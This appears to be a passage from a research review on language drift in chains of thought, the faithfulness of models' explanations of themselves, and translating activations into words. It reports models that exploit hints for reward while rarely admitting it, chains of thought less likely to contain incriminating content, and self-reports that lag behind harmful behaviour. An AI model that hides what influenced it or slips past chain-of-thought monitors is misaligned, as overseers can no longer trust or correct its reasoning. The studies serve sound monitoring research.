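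Other published samples are just hard to read. A sample from o3 contains "is parted of conversation", and one from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 contains "Ear illusions." In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher from the o3 work said that the repetition of words like "disclaim" came almost entirely from safety training, and that earlier capability training had already changed what words meant. If so, a developer could remove the repetition and still have a model whose words mislead readers.

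Companies choose which samples to publish and rarely say how much they trained a model to write readable chains of thought. A readable chain of thought may therefore result from that training, as it probably does in R1's case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there, but this isn't evidence of language drift.

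### What the reward allows

Sullivan and Koller approach the problem mathematically, by asking how far each kind of training allows a model to move from human language. For a prompt $x$, a model $\pi$ gives a probability to every pair of a chain of thought $z$ and an answer $y$. They compare these probabilities with $P$, the probabilities of the same texts in human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

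Nobody can calculate $P$, but the proofs need only that it exists and gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. They prove three theorems:

1. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), drift has no upper limit. For any starting model, some sequence of versions has a reward that never falls and a final $\mathrm{LD}$ as large as we like.
2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), drift has a limit. If the model's fit to the example texts never gets worse, $\mathrm{LD}$ stays below some finite number $\gamma$.
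3. In RLVR, any limit on drift also limits the reward. For every limit $\epsilon$ there is a looser limit $\delta$ that allows a higher expected reward $R$:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}R(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}R(\pi)$$

The proof of the first theorem uses a hypothetical machine that writes the least human-like chain of thought possible and then always gives the right answer. Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time, and we blend it with this machine. When the machine writes 90% of the output, accuracy is 92%, and ordinary text is a tenth as probable as before. This adds ln(10), or about 2.3 nats, to the drift. (Nats are the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.) At 99%, accuracy is 99.2% and the added drift is 4.6 nats. The reward keeps rising as the drift grows, so it doesn't limit the drift. But the proof doesn't show that any real training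 method would follow this path.

In SFT, the example texts are fixed, so a model that moves too far from them fits them worse. This limits drift, but the limit may be too high to matter. If people write some solution a million times more often than it appears in the examples, Sullivan and Koller's formula for $\gamma$ gives at least about a million nats.

### Does a higher reward require stranger text?

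Sullivan and Koller draw their most worrying conclusion from the third theorem. They conclude that we must accept more and more language drift if developers keep improving the most capable models with RLVR. But the theorem is about $\mathrm{LD}$, which can rise while a model's chain of thought stays perfectly clear.

Suppose people always write the same clear working for a sum, then answer 7, correctly, 90% of the time and slip to 8 the other 10%. A model copies their working word for word but answers 7 more reliably:

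| Model's accuracy | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

The drift goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%, and the proof relies only on the model no longer making a mistake that people sometimes make. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in the theorem can come from the answers, with no change to the chain of thought.

The measure also counts a loss of variety as drift. If people begin their last line with "So" half the time and "Therefore" the other half, and a model writes "So" 99% of the time, then

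$$\mathrm{LD}=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61$$

A second model that writes gibberish 80% of the time and each of the two words 10% of the time has a drift of ln(0.5/0.1), which is also about 1.61. Their drift is the same even though we could read everything the first model writes and only a fifth of what the second writes. If we swapped $P$ and $\pi$ in the KL divergence, the first model would score 0.64, and the second would score far higher because people almost never write its gibberish.

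Sullivan and Koller reply with the example of a task so hard that most people would fail it, so human text on the task consists mainly of wrong working followed by wrong answers. If a model kept that working but gave right answers, the working could no longer mean what it did before. That seems correct, but the model could instead write correct working in plain English. If nine people in ten get a puzzle wrong and a model explains the right solution clearly 99.9% of the time, its drift is about 5.9 nats, even though every word of its explanation keeps its usual meaning.

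The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable chains of thought reduce performance. It also leaves open how much drift a useful level of reward requires, as Sullivan and Koller say, and they haven't yet tested it experimentally. Readability may still lower performance in practice, and DeepSeek's slight loss in coding is a small piece of evidence that it does.

### Why training may change little

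Reinforcement learning often changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded only success and added no KL penalty. At similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less of what they could do before. Their KL divergence from the original model was also smaller, and this measure alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

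This seems to be because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own outputs. Training makes the successful outputs, which were already fairly probable, more probable. SFT can make any output more probable, however unlikely it was before. Shenfeld and colleagues show this with a small network that sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. If the network already tends to answer "4" for a picture of a 4, reinforcement learning rewards that answer, while an arbitrary SFT example labelled "8" trains the network to change it. When they chose SFT examples as close as possible to the original network's answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

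This makes large drift in ordinary training less likely, but it doesn't contradict the first two theorems, which concern the largest possible drift. A small KL divergence still can't rule out a change of meaning.

Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis would explain both kinds of result. If a model can already solve a task some of the time, training only has to make it succeed more often, and its language can stay the same. If the task is new, the model has to learn new ways to solve it, and unusual language can develop along with them because no one is scoring the chain of thought.

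### A test on school maths

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with SFT, using a different random seed each time.

They couldn't measure $\mathrm{LD}$ directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, had used a similar test, in which a weaker model tries to continue a partial chain of thought. Sullivan and Koller's version worked like this:

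1. The trained model solves a problem.
2. The researchers cut its chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length.
3. Three small chat models see each part, without the problem itself, and guess the final answer.
4. A guess counts if it matches the trained model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

For example, a reader that has seen $12 for notebooks and $4 for pens can guess 16. Hiding the problem prevents the readers from solving it themselves. In a second test, the readers were the other four models that had the same kind of training.

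| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, chat models reading | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility gap, sibling models reading | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

The first row counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the untrained models often went on to invent new problems. The legibility gap is the RLVR score minus the SFT score, summed over the cutting points. It is not a percentage, and a negative number means the RLVR text was harder to follow.

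The results fit the hypothesis. The task was new to Llama and Gemma, and their text became harder to follow under RLVR than under SFT. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, and the difference between the two training methods was close to zero for it. But with only three models, any other difference between Qwen and the other two could explain the pattern equally well.

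The gap might also reflect where the answer appears in the text. Llama's RLVR solutions often spell out facts from the problem, such as "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8." If this padding pushes the important calculation towards the end, a reader who has seen 80% of the text has less useful information, even though every sentence is clear.

Sullivan and Koller also conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, because the sibling models had trouble reading one another's text too. If all the Llama runs had developed the same private language, they should have read each other's text easily, so the result counts against a fully shared language. It's weaker evidence that each run had its own language, since text that is unclear to everyone would produce the same result. If Sullivan and Koller are right, developers couldn't rely on a second model with the same training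 to monitor the first.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge other limits. They used one dataset and very small models, whose text never became as illegible as the worst published samples from large ones. Their chat models are only a rough substitute for human readers and have probably drifted themselves. To check that the trained models were using their chains of thought, Sullivan and Koller swapped in chains from different problems, which made the original answer less probable in every case they report.

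The legibility test doesn't distinguish between readers who failed because the text was confusing and those who failed because a word had changed its meaning. Sullivan and Koller rely on examples to make that distinction. In one problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. After RLVR, Llama wrote that "The total cost of the dog is $100" and ended with the right price for the grooming. They take this as a change in what the phrase refers to, since the problem never mentions the price of the dog.

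"The cost of the dog" could just as well be a small model's clumsy English. After RLVR, Llama also wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25, but Gemma made the same kind of reversal after SFT, writing "10 - 15 = 5", so the reversal is weak evidence that RLVR gave the minus sign a new meaning. To show that "the cost of the dog" had changed its meaning, someone would have to tally what the phrase refers to across many problems, before and after training, much as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for "watchers".

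## Do a model's explanations of itself keep up when its behaviour changes?

The customer-service model's explanations still included the claim that it wrote longer replies to polite requests after training had made this false. A developer can catch such an error by rewording messages and measuring the replies, but only in the explanations someone thinks to check. Ideally, a model's explanations would change along with its behaviour. Researchers have looked for this in chains of thought, in models' descriptions of themselves after fine-tuning, and in models trained to explain their own answers.

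### Removing a cue

In a counterfactual test of an explanation, researchers run the model with and without a cue in the input, such as a hint about the answer, and compare the results with the model's explanation. If removing the hint changes the answer, the hint influenced it, and an explanation that leaves out the hint isn't faithful.

Researchers can also let the model choose the cue. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked models which words mattered most to their answers, masked those words, and checked whether the answers changed. In one item, models had to say how "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" relates to "There are ten children playing". To explain the contradiction, people picked "five" and "ten", while Llama 3 8B picked "children" and "playing". The model's choice is implausible, but only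 masking the words can show whether it is also unfaithful.

A model can fail this test simply because it gives nearly every item the same label, as some of the models did before fine-tuning. Masking words is then unlikely to change the label. Fine-tuning on the task made the explanations more faithful by this measure.

### How often models mention a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran counterfactual tests on chains of thought by adding misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the answer in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

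They also found more direct evidence that explanations can fail to keep up with changes in behaviour. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that contained one, or about 29%. When a hint influenced the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%, the highest. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with the user.

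These higher rates don't show that reasoning models have become more faithful since 2025, because the models and the scoring were different. In an earlier comparison, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of them. Such a search can wrongly count sentences that mention the hint but deny relying on it.

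An explanation that omits one influence can still be informative about others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which a second model reads the first model's explanation and predicts the first model's answer to a related question. For example, the second model might read an explanation of the first's judgment about one patient's risk of heart disease, then predict its judgment about a slightly different patient. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested. Chen and colleagues' hints were a harder test because they gave the models a reason for their answers that a respectable-sounding explanation would leave out.

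Developers could run faithfulness tests before and after post-training to see whether it made a model's explanations less faithful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of these tests.

### Can a model describe what fine-tuning did to it?

Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe behaviour it learned only from examples. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reported it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code or make risky decisions, using training data that didn't describe the behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that can state, "The code I write is insecure." However, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable in models that haven't been trained to describe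 themselves.

A very small change to a model's weights can be enough to let it describe the behaviour it has learned. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. They reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding a single vector to the activations. If fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector whatever the input, the vector is also present when someone asks the model about itself, and it can influence the answer.

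This account also predicts when self-awareness should fail. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that it weakens when a behaviour depends on a trigger. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain word. If a question about its coding habits doesn't contain that word, the shift in its activations may not occur, and the model could say that its code is secure.

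*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether a model's self-descriptions change with its behaviour, both when it becomes harmful and when it is realigned. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, which made the models broadly harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on the same questions with correct answers. At each stage, they scored the models' responses to provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful.

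| GPT-4.1 models trained on trivia | Harmfulness of responses | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Both scores were close to zero before any of this training. Across 15 versions of the models, including some trained on code, the correlation between harmfulness and self-ratings was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get useful signals about a model's safety by asking it.

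In the second row of the table, the correct answers brought the self-ratings more than four fifths of the way back to normal, but brought harmfulness less than halfway back. The full-size model recovered most of its good behaviour, with a final harmfulness of 0.18, but the smaller models described themselves as largely harmless while still giving harmful responses. Part of the difference could come from the scoring, which counted only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Even so, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have stopped the repair too early.

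The high self-ratings after the first stage also have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. Fine-tuning on bad examples seems to strengthen a "toxic persona" inside a model, and a model playing that persona would call itself harmful, just as it would answer any other question in character.

### Is the description about this model?

A model's accurate description of itself may just be a good guess about AI models in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 models and nine behavioural evaluations. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measurements. For comparison, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

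| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and worse than asking other models about themselves. Frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably better than those of smaller models. Models did describe themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On evaluations where a high rate meant more harmful behaviour, they gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves.

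Other researchers have found more self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning information about it that an outside observer couldn't work out. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such results can be reconciled with theirs because a model can predict its answer to one question using the same computation that would produce the answer. To predict how often it gives in across hundreds of law questions, the model would have to have learned that rate as a fact, since no single computation contains it.

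They also fine-tuned each of four models on records of its own measured behaviour, to give it self-knowledge. The models learned to predict the recorded rates, but the fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so their predictions could be stale, describing how the models behaved before it.

### Training a model to explain its own computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tries to improve self-explanation by training models to answer three kinds of question about a target model: what a feature responds to, how replacing an activation affects the target's answer, and how deleting a hint from the input affects it. The correct answers used in training come from experiments. To look for privileged access, the paper compares a copy of the target model with a different model given the same training.

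| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Replacing an activation | Deleting a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The figures are the share of explanations that were exactly right. The untrained model did badly partly because it predicted in only 8.6% of cases that deleting the hint would change its answer, when deleting it changed the answer in about half. After training, Qwen explained its own behaviour much better than Llama explained Qwen's, which supports the idea that a model has privileged access to information about itself.

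Some of this advantage probably comes from similarity between the explaining model and the target, though. The older Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's features just as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, scoring 77.0 against 76.2. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored no higher than 74.1 on the same features.

In these experiments, the model being explained was always the original, frozen one. Training changes the copy that does the explaining, so its explanations could be perfect for the original but false for the copy itself. A developer who releases the trained copy needs explanations of that copy.

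### Why fixed labels should go stale

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained model explains its original behaviour or its current behaviour. They recorded how an original model $M_0$ answered questions with and without a cue, turned the results into explanation labels, and trained the model on those labels. The labels stayed the same throughout training, while the model's answers to the questions gradually changed. A model that learned the labels perfectly would therefore end training with explanations that described $M_0$'s behaviour instead of its own.

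To limit the change in behaviour, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\left[-\log p_M(e\mid q)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{M_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The first term trains the model $M$ to give the explanation $e$ when asked the question $q$, such as how its answer would change without the hint. The second term is a KL penalty, weighted by $\lambda$ (usually 1), that reduces how much the model's ordinary answers $y$ to inputs $x$ change during this training. Some answers still end up different.

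Here is how a made-up question might go through the procedure. It follows the format of Hint-MMLU, a multiple-choice test with a hint added to each question.

1. The original model sees "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? A. Oxygen. B. Nitrogen. C. Argon. D. Carbon dioxide. Hint: A." It follows the hint and answers A.
2. The researchers delete the hint, and the model answers B. The correct explanation of the original model is therefore "The response would change to B."
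3. They keep this question for testing and train the model on labels for about 12,600 others.
4. They run the trained model on the question, and it now answers B with or without the hint. The correct explanation of the trained model is that its response would not change.
5. They ask the trained model what would happen if they removed the hint.

If the model's explanation is that its answer would change to B, it matches "Orig", the explanation of the original model. If the explanation is that the answer wouldn't change, it matches "Self", the explanation of the model's current behaviour. Guo and colleagues score both over all the test questions and call a higher score on Self than on Orig "introspective coupling".

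### Which version did the models explain?

The models trained with the penalty explained their current behaviour better, although every label described the original model. For Qwen3-8B on Hint-MMLU, about 88% of the explanations matched Self and 78.5% matched Orig. The whole difference comes from questions on which the two correct explanations disagree, as they do in the example about the atmosphere. On those questions, the models mostly sided with their current behaviour:

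| Task | Cue | Disagreements resolved in favour of current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice questions | A suggested answer | 79% |
| Judging whether a Reddit user behaved badly | An instruction placed before the story | 82% |
| Refusing or answering a request | A description of the user's role | 63% |

The refusal task was harder because the model had to predict what kind of reply it would write, rather than a single letter or verdict. The result for Hint-MMLU also held for four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

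Without the penalty, the result reversed and the explanations matched the original model better. The model's behaviour had also changed much more. During training on Hint-MMLU, its answers with and without the hint both stayed the same on about 54% of questions, compared with 86% with the penalty.

To test whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on correct explanations of the trained one. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the trained model itself. This is good evidence that the trained model was using something about itself that the copy lacked.

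### A shared computation

Guo and colleagues suspected that a trained model answers questions about its behaviour by reusing the computation that produces the behaviour. To test this, they took pairs of prompts with the same hint, one where the hint changed the model's answer and one where it didn't. They copied the activation at one layer and token from one prompt into the run on the other, and measured how far the output moved:

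$$\mathrm{NLD}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for an output. If an answer scores 6 in the source run, 2 in the target run and 4 after the copying, the normalised logit difference (NLD) is 0.5, meaning that the copied activation accounted for half the difference between the runs. The NLD was calculated separately for the model's answer and its explanation, at many layers and tokens.

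In the model trained with the penalty, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so the activations that changed the answer usually changed the explanation too. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty and about 0.20 in the original model. The comparison with the original model is weak evidence because that model can hardly explain itself. The model trained without the penalty had learned to give explanations, so its lower correlation is more informative.

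A model's explanation has to state the answer it would give without the hint, and the evidence for shared computation is less complete for that answer. The effects were correlated when the researchers copied activations from a "would change" prompt into a "would not change" prompt, but not when they copied them in the other direction. Guo and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

### How accurate do the labels have to be?

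Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on how many of the labels are true of the model at that point in training. If most are true, the model can predict them correctly by working out what it would do itself. If most are false, that method fails, and the model has to learn about the original model some other way.

A very light penalty kept the labels mostly true. Coupling appeared at a $\lambda$ of about 0.005 and remained at higher values. In a more direct test, the researchers rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share were true of the current model and the rest were random errors. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were true, and explanations became poor by either standard at 60% or below. The model's behaviour changed by the same amount in each case, so the accuracy of the labels seemed to matter more than closeness to the original model.

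They also replaced Qwen's labels with ones that described Llama 3.1 8B, while still keeping Qwen's behaviour close to its starting point. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of questions. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than the behaviour of either original model, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Developers might therefore be able to reuse labels from a similar model, with some loss of accuracy.

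This result is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 70%, since far fewer than 70% of Llama's labels were true of Qwen. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, may partly explain the discrepancy. The 70% threshold comes from a single training setup, which used a learning rate five times higher than usual because even very inaccurate labels did little harm at the usual rate.

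The main evidence against the hypothesis also came from varying the learning rate. Raising the rate moved the model's behaviour much further from the original, so fewer labels were true of it. Both scores fell, but Orig fell faster, so the advantage of Self over Orig grew. At the lowest rate Guo and colleagues tried, the model changed least and Self had no advantage. They report this pattern as counter-evidence and do not explain it. Because the gap can widen while explanations get worse, the Self score is a better measure of their accuracy than the gap.

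Coupling also depends on the training method. Low-rank adapters, which are commonly used to reduce the computation needed for training, produced no coupling up to rank 80. It appeared at rank 96 and grew with larger adapters.

### Behaviour changed by other training

So far, the explanation training itself had caused the changes in behaviour. Developers would more often combine explanation training with other training that changes behaviour for other purposes. Guo and colleagues first added invented science questions to the training, such as one about the "sorvian crystal", with answers like "Tilmare-zi". The model learned to answer these questions but was not trained to explain its answers.

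It nevertheless explained 90.5% of those answers correctly. On new nonsense questions, it was right 79.8% of the time. It usually followed the hint on these questions, so predicting that its answer would change was easy. But it also had to name which of four meaningless options it would choose without the hint. A model trained only on the original explanations did no better than chance at predicting these answers.

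Then they used four more ordinary kinds of training data: real conversations with users, warm and empathetic replies, general web text, and direct refusals of harmful requests. Training on warm replies is a useful case because it makes models more likely to agree with users. In all four cases the model's behaviour changed, and its explanations matched its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also matched it better than the explanations of a model that had only the explanation training did. The labels had not changed, so the explanations must have followed the new behaviour.

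This is the best evidence so far that explanations can keep up with further training, but it only covers behaviour that changed *during* explanation training. If a company trained a model to explain itself and then fine-tuned it on customer-service traffic alone, the link between its behaviour and its explanations might weaken, and these experiments don't test that.

### What a correct prediction leaves out

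Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of cue and one form of question, so they don't know whether a model that can explain the effect of hints could also explain the effect of a user's stated job. The method also needs behaviour that varies. Qwen almost never switched from answering a request to refusing it when the researchers removed the description of the user's role, so it never learned to predict that change.

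A correct prediction also reveals little about why the model behaves as it does. "The response would change to B" shows that the hint mattered, but not whether the model trusted the user or was unsure of the answer. The prediction also covers only the cue that the question asks about. Suppose someone asks the customer-service model whether it would write a shorter reply if the message were less polite. After fine-tuning, it could correctly say no, and its explanation would be up to date. But the manager still wouldn't learn that reply length now depends on whether the customer seems likely to leave, unless someone thought to ask about that.

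*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets out conditions for stronger evidence of introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model's report must depend on something nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is that the model must represent its internal states as states of itself. Merely using those states, as a model does when it judges the sentiment of a film review, would not count as introspection.

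Singh and colleagues found weaknesses in earlier experiments on whether models can report their internal states. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings did as well, so the task didn't require access to internal states. In another, models had to report whether someone had inserted a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported this as an insertion too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than the insertion itself.

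Guo and colleagues' models do better on the first condition, since an outside copy with similar training explained them less well than they explained themselves. They may not meet the second, because a model could predict its answer by silently working through the question without the hint. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim that their models are aware of their own reasoning. Silently working through the question may even help keep explanations up to date, since the model uses its current weights each time.

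## Can internal activations be translated into words faithfully?

A model's explanation of itself covers only what someone thinks to ask about. Researchers have therefore tried to translate activations directly into ordinary sentences, which could reveal information that nobody requested. For example, a manager could read a description of the customer-service model's activation just before a reply and might find the words "customer about to leave." However, it is hard to find out whether such a description is true.

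### Learning from known answers

The most direct way to train a translator is to use activations whose content researchers already know. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt) takes these activations from conversations that contain an instruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. Researchers record an activation from the conversation and train a model to answer a question about it, such as how the assistant engages the user. They know the right answer from the instruction.

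In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models of this kind on more varied tasks. An activation oracle takes an activation and any question about it, and answers in ordinary language. The oracles worked in settings unlike those they were trained on. They also matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks, which test whether an investigator can find out what is wrong with a model.

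Both methods depend on labelled answers, which researchers have only for some kinds of content. Nobody has a reliable label, for example, for whether a model suspects it is being tested. An oracle has to generalise from easier questions to that one, and the question may suggest a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on LatentQA's data, simply rewording the questions shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an unrelated reason about a memorable brand name.

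### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither labels nor questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built it from two copies of the model they wanted to study, which they call the target. It makes a round trip from activation to text and back:

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
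2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt with $h$ inserted where a word's starting vector would normally go. It writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the chosen layer, reads only the description and turns it into a vector.
4. The researchers measure how far this vector is from the original activation.

Training minimises the average squared distance:

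$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

$\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the activation from the description. The verbalizer must be trained with reinforcement learning because it samples its words. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to the best reconstructions more likely.

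Before any of this, both copies go through a warm start, a round of supervised fine-tuning on summaries. To write each summary, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads a passage up to some token and lists what a language model would probably be attending to at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

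$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start usually brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### The training could cause language drift

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The verbalizer and reconstructor are much like the speaker and listener in the experiments on language drift. Both learn at once, and the reward depends only on whether the listener recovers the right thing. If the verbalizer wrote "French" for every Spanish text and "Spanish" for every French one, the reconstructor could learn the swap, and the loss would be just as low.

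The warm start makes this less likely. In early runs without it, some verbalizers came to write garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which keeps the verbalizer's word choice close to what it was after the warm start. A wholesale swap is therefore improbable, just as two agents that both start with good English tend to settle on English. The penalty protects details less, because it is the same for a true word and an equally probable false one.

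In the warm start, the verbalizer learns to write Opus 4.5's guesses about the target model, which Opus makes from the passage without seeing the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

To test whether the verbalizer and reconstructor shared a private code, the researchers rewrote the descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing, and translating into French each lowered it only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor isn't relying on exact wording, but weaker evidence that the words keep their meanings. If the verbalizer wrote "French" for "Spanish", for example, a paraphrase could preserve the swap. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the score from the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer to the score from an independent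 one. A code that only the original pair understood would lower the independent score.

Some language drift did occur. The quality of the writing declined steadily during training, which is unsurprising when nothing rewards good writing.

### Russian replies and a rhyme about a mouse

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

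Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the model had learned from faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The case is persuasive because the descriptions led to a hypothesis that the researchers could test without the NLA and that could have turned out false.

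They also tested a description by editing it. Asked to continue "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference $\Delta$ between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break:

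$$h\;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

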